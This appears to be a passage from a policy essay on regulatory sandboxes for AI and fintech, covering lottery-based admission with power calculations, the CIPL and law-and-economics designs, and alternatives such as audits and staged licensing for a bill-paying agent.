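Admitting applicants by lottery could show whether a sandbox improves firms' behaviour or merely selects better firms, which none of these rules would do. Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin argue in *Randomizing Law* that governments should use randomised trials to find out whether laws and regulations work. A sandbox suits such a trial because it already turns most applicants away.

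The FCA would first remove applicants whose products were out of scope, unready or plainly unsafe. It would then draw 14 firms at random from the rest. Every firm in the draw would agree beforehand to report its complaints, customer losses and rule breaches for three years, whether or not it won a place.

Only chance would separate the winners from the losers, so any difference in their later behaviour would be a treatment effect, apart from random variation. Comparing the losers with the firms that failed the first check would show how well the FCA's screening worked. Better firms may also be more likely to apply in the first place. Hellmann and colleagues call this signalling, and they had to combine it with the FCA's selection. Measuring it would require data on firms that never applied.

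Winners that dropped out before testing would still have to be counted as winners. Otherwise the comparison would favour the sandbox, because only the winners organised enough to reach a test would be left in the group.

The weakness is the number of firms. The table shows how many firms the FCA would need to follow for an 80% chance of detecting the sandbox's effect at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes that a third of eligible firms would break a rule within three years if they stayed outside the sandbox, and that the FCA follows equal numbers of winners and losers.

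| Reduction in rule-breaking | Share of winners that break a rule | Firms needed in each group | Years of admissions at 14 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 8% | 38 | 3 |
| Half | 17% | 102 | 7 |
| One quarter | 25% | 463 | 33 |

The figures come from a standard approximation:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n is the number of firms in each group, p₁ is the share of losers that break a rule, and p₂ is the share of winners that do. The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. Halving the difference between p₁ and p₂ roughly quadruples the number of firms needed.

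A single year's draw would be almost useless. Even if the sandbox prevented every breach, the result would be statistically significant only if at least five of the 14 firms that lost the draw broke a rule, which would happen about 52% of the time. Dropout would make an effect even harder to detect. If only 60% of winners went on to test, and testing halved their rule-breaking, the FCA would need about 315 firms in each group, or more than 22 years of admissions.

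Following more losers would help, because they don't take up places. With four losers for every winner, and no dropout, about 55 winners would be enough to detect a halving, and admitting them would take four years instead of seven. The FCA would need about 70 eligible applicants a year, so it would probably have to relax its tests of novelty and need. Smaller schemes could not do this. Arizona's fintech sandbox had one current participant and 13 former ones after about five years, according to Allen.

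A lottery among customers would produce answers much faster. If 1,000 households wanted the bill-paying agent, the firm could give it to 500 at random and ask the others to wait six months. If 20% of the waiting households paid a bill late in that time, and only about 13% of those with the agent did, the test would have a good chance of detecting the difference. Unlike the lottery among firms, which tests whether the sandbox is worth running, this would test whether the agent helps its customers.

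Admitting firms by lottery would also reduce the risk of capture, because officials would have less of their own judgement to defend if a firm failed. But a lottery would conflict with CIPL's advice to choose the projects that offer the most public benefit and learning. The FCA could reserve a few places for products it particularly wanted to study and leave those firms out of the comparison.

### Two designs for AI sandboxes

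The law-and-economics design starts with market failure. The developer of an AI system knows more about its faults than buyers or regulators do, and other people bear some of the harm. Large companies' advantages in data and computing power also keep smaller ones out. A sandbox could help with each problem by revealing test results to the regulator, making firms fix faults before launch, and reducing the cost of compliance for small firms. In an estimate made for the EU, that cost is up to €300,000 for a small company with one high-risk system.

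The design also accounts for the risk of government failure, including regulatory capture and lack of expertise. It calls for specialist staff, on-site inspections, strict conflict-of-interest rules and test methods suited to each kind of AI. A model that sorts applications might be tested against a fixed benchmark, while an agent that acts in changing conditions would need repeated stress tests. Firms would explain in their test plans how they intended to attack their own products.

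CIPL studied existing sandboxes and interviewed regulators and participants. Its advice overlaps with the law-and-economics design on clear entry and exit criteria, adequate staff and sharing what regulators learn. The two differ more on how a regulator should treat the firms:

| Question | Law-and-economics design | CIPL |
|---|---|---|
| What should the public see? | Results, with identifying details removed where feasible | Exit reports or summaries, with strong protection for commercial information |
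| How strict should the regulator be? | Guard against capture and weak enforcement | Move from enforcement towards collaboration, with leniency for firms acting in good faith |
| What about different national sandboxes? | Stop firms from shopping for the most lenient | Have countries recognise each other's results |

The conflict over confidentiality matters most for assurance. CIPL reasonably argues that firms will hide problems from a regulator that might reveal their trade secrets. An agent's instructions and source code could well be trade secrets, but a firm should not be able to hide how many customers lost money merely because the number would hurt sales. A regulator could settle this by listing, before anyone applies, the figures it will always publish.

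CIPL recommends forms of leniency such as the comfort letters that the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses to reassure firms acting in good faith that they will not face immediate penalties. Such letters could encourage firms to report faults early, but they could also protect a careless firm unless they stop applying when the firm conceals an incident or causes harm above a set threshold.

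Neither design deals adequately with the reputation firms gain from being in a sandbox. CIPL lists investor funding among the benefits. The law-and-economics design lists credibility with investors, but also warns that sandboxes can become window dressing. The compliance score it proposes would be an even more valuable advertisement for firms. Its suggested indicators of success include less biased systems, faster approvals and the share of small firms, but not customers' losses.

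### Should there be a sandbox at all?

Wolf-Georg Ringe, a law professor at the University of Hamburg, argued for AI sandboxes in Oxford Law Blogs (2023) as a third way between strict regulation and leaving AI to the market. His best argument is that a regulator can change the terms of a sandbox much faster than a parliament can change a law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Ringe thought parts of it were already outdated two years later.

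Ringe wanted an "experimentation clause" that would give regulators real freedom to apply the law flexibly. He thought the sandbox in the draft Act, which lacked one, was closer to a "symbolic marketing trick". The final Act requires sandboxes, which the draft did not, but it still gives authorities no general power to waive EU law. Ringe admits that sandboxes are expensive and can have inadequate safeguards. He argues that they can help ensure AI is safe, but he does not say how much testing that would take.

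Allen thinks policymakers should ask whether they need a sandbox before they discuss its design. She mainly objects that sandboxes weaken rules that protect the public, in the hope that private innovation will eventually benefit everyone. Firms suggest the replacement safeguards but may not understand why the original rules exist. She cites research by Cristie Ford and Quinn Ashkenazy suggesting that sandboxes suit closed or over-regulated industries. AI already attracts enormous investment, so she sees little reason to encourage it by relaxing the rules.

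Part of her case is out of date. In 2025 she doubted that generative AI would prove useful, citing evidence such as a 2024 study in which specialised legal tools gave incorrect information more than 17% of the time. Models have improved greatly since then. But this hardly weakens her main argument, because a useful and well-funded product needs special treatment less.

Regulators can often learn what they need without waiving rules. A firm can test the bill-paying agent under an ordinary or restricted licence, and the regulator can demand the same data. Ringe's argument for waivers is stronger where a rule prevents the test, such as a requirement that customers confirm each payment. In that case, a narrow waiver with the safeguards described above could produce evidence the regulator could not otherwise get.

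### Guidance, audit and staged licensing

Guidance without waivers is the cheapest alternative. According to CIPL, the ICO answers novel questions from innovators within 15 working days, and four UK regulators ran a joint advice service for AI and digital firms as a one-year pilot from April 2024. Even CIPL, which favours sandboxes, recommends lighter tools for straightforward questions. Guidance could settle legal questions about the bill-paying agent, but it would provide no evidence of how often the agent makes mistakes.

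An independent audit could provide some credibility. The auditor could give the agent thousands of genuine and forged invoices, try to make it exceed its payment limit, and test whether it can be switched off. Regulators could require an audit of every firm, including those that would never apply to a sandbox. But an audit before launch would miss how real customers and banks behave, and a firm that could choose its auditor would have a reason to pick a lenient one.

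Staged licensing would let every qualifying firm start small and grow as its record improved. Allen cites the support of UNSGSA and CCAF for licensing in proportion to risk, which is open to a whole class of firms, unlike a place in a sandbox. For the bill-paying agent, each stage could last six months and have ten times as many households as the one before. The last column assumes that no severe harm has occurred at any stage:

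| Stage | Households | Payments in the stage | Upper bound on the rate of severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 300,000 | 1 in 110,000 |
| 3 | 50,000 | 3,000,000 | 1 in 1.1 million |

The regulator could expand the test tenfold at each stage without expecting much more harm than before. If the true rate of severe harm were at the upper bound after stage 1, stage 2 would include about 30 severely harmful payments, and the same calculation gives about 27 for stage 3. Any severe incident would stop the expansion.

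Going straight from 50,000 households to three million would be riskier. The agent would make 180 million payments in six months, and the bound would allow about 160 severely harmful ones, so the regulator would want at least one more stage in between. The calculation also holds only if the agent stays the same for 18 months or retesting catches any dangerous change. Staged licensing would cost more than a sandbox overall, because the regulator would have to supervise every seller instead of 14 a year. The regulator would still need an auditor to test the agent with forged invoices.
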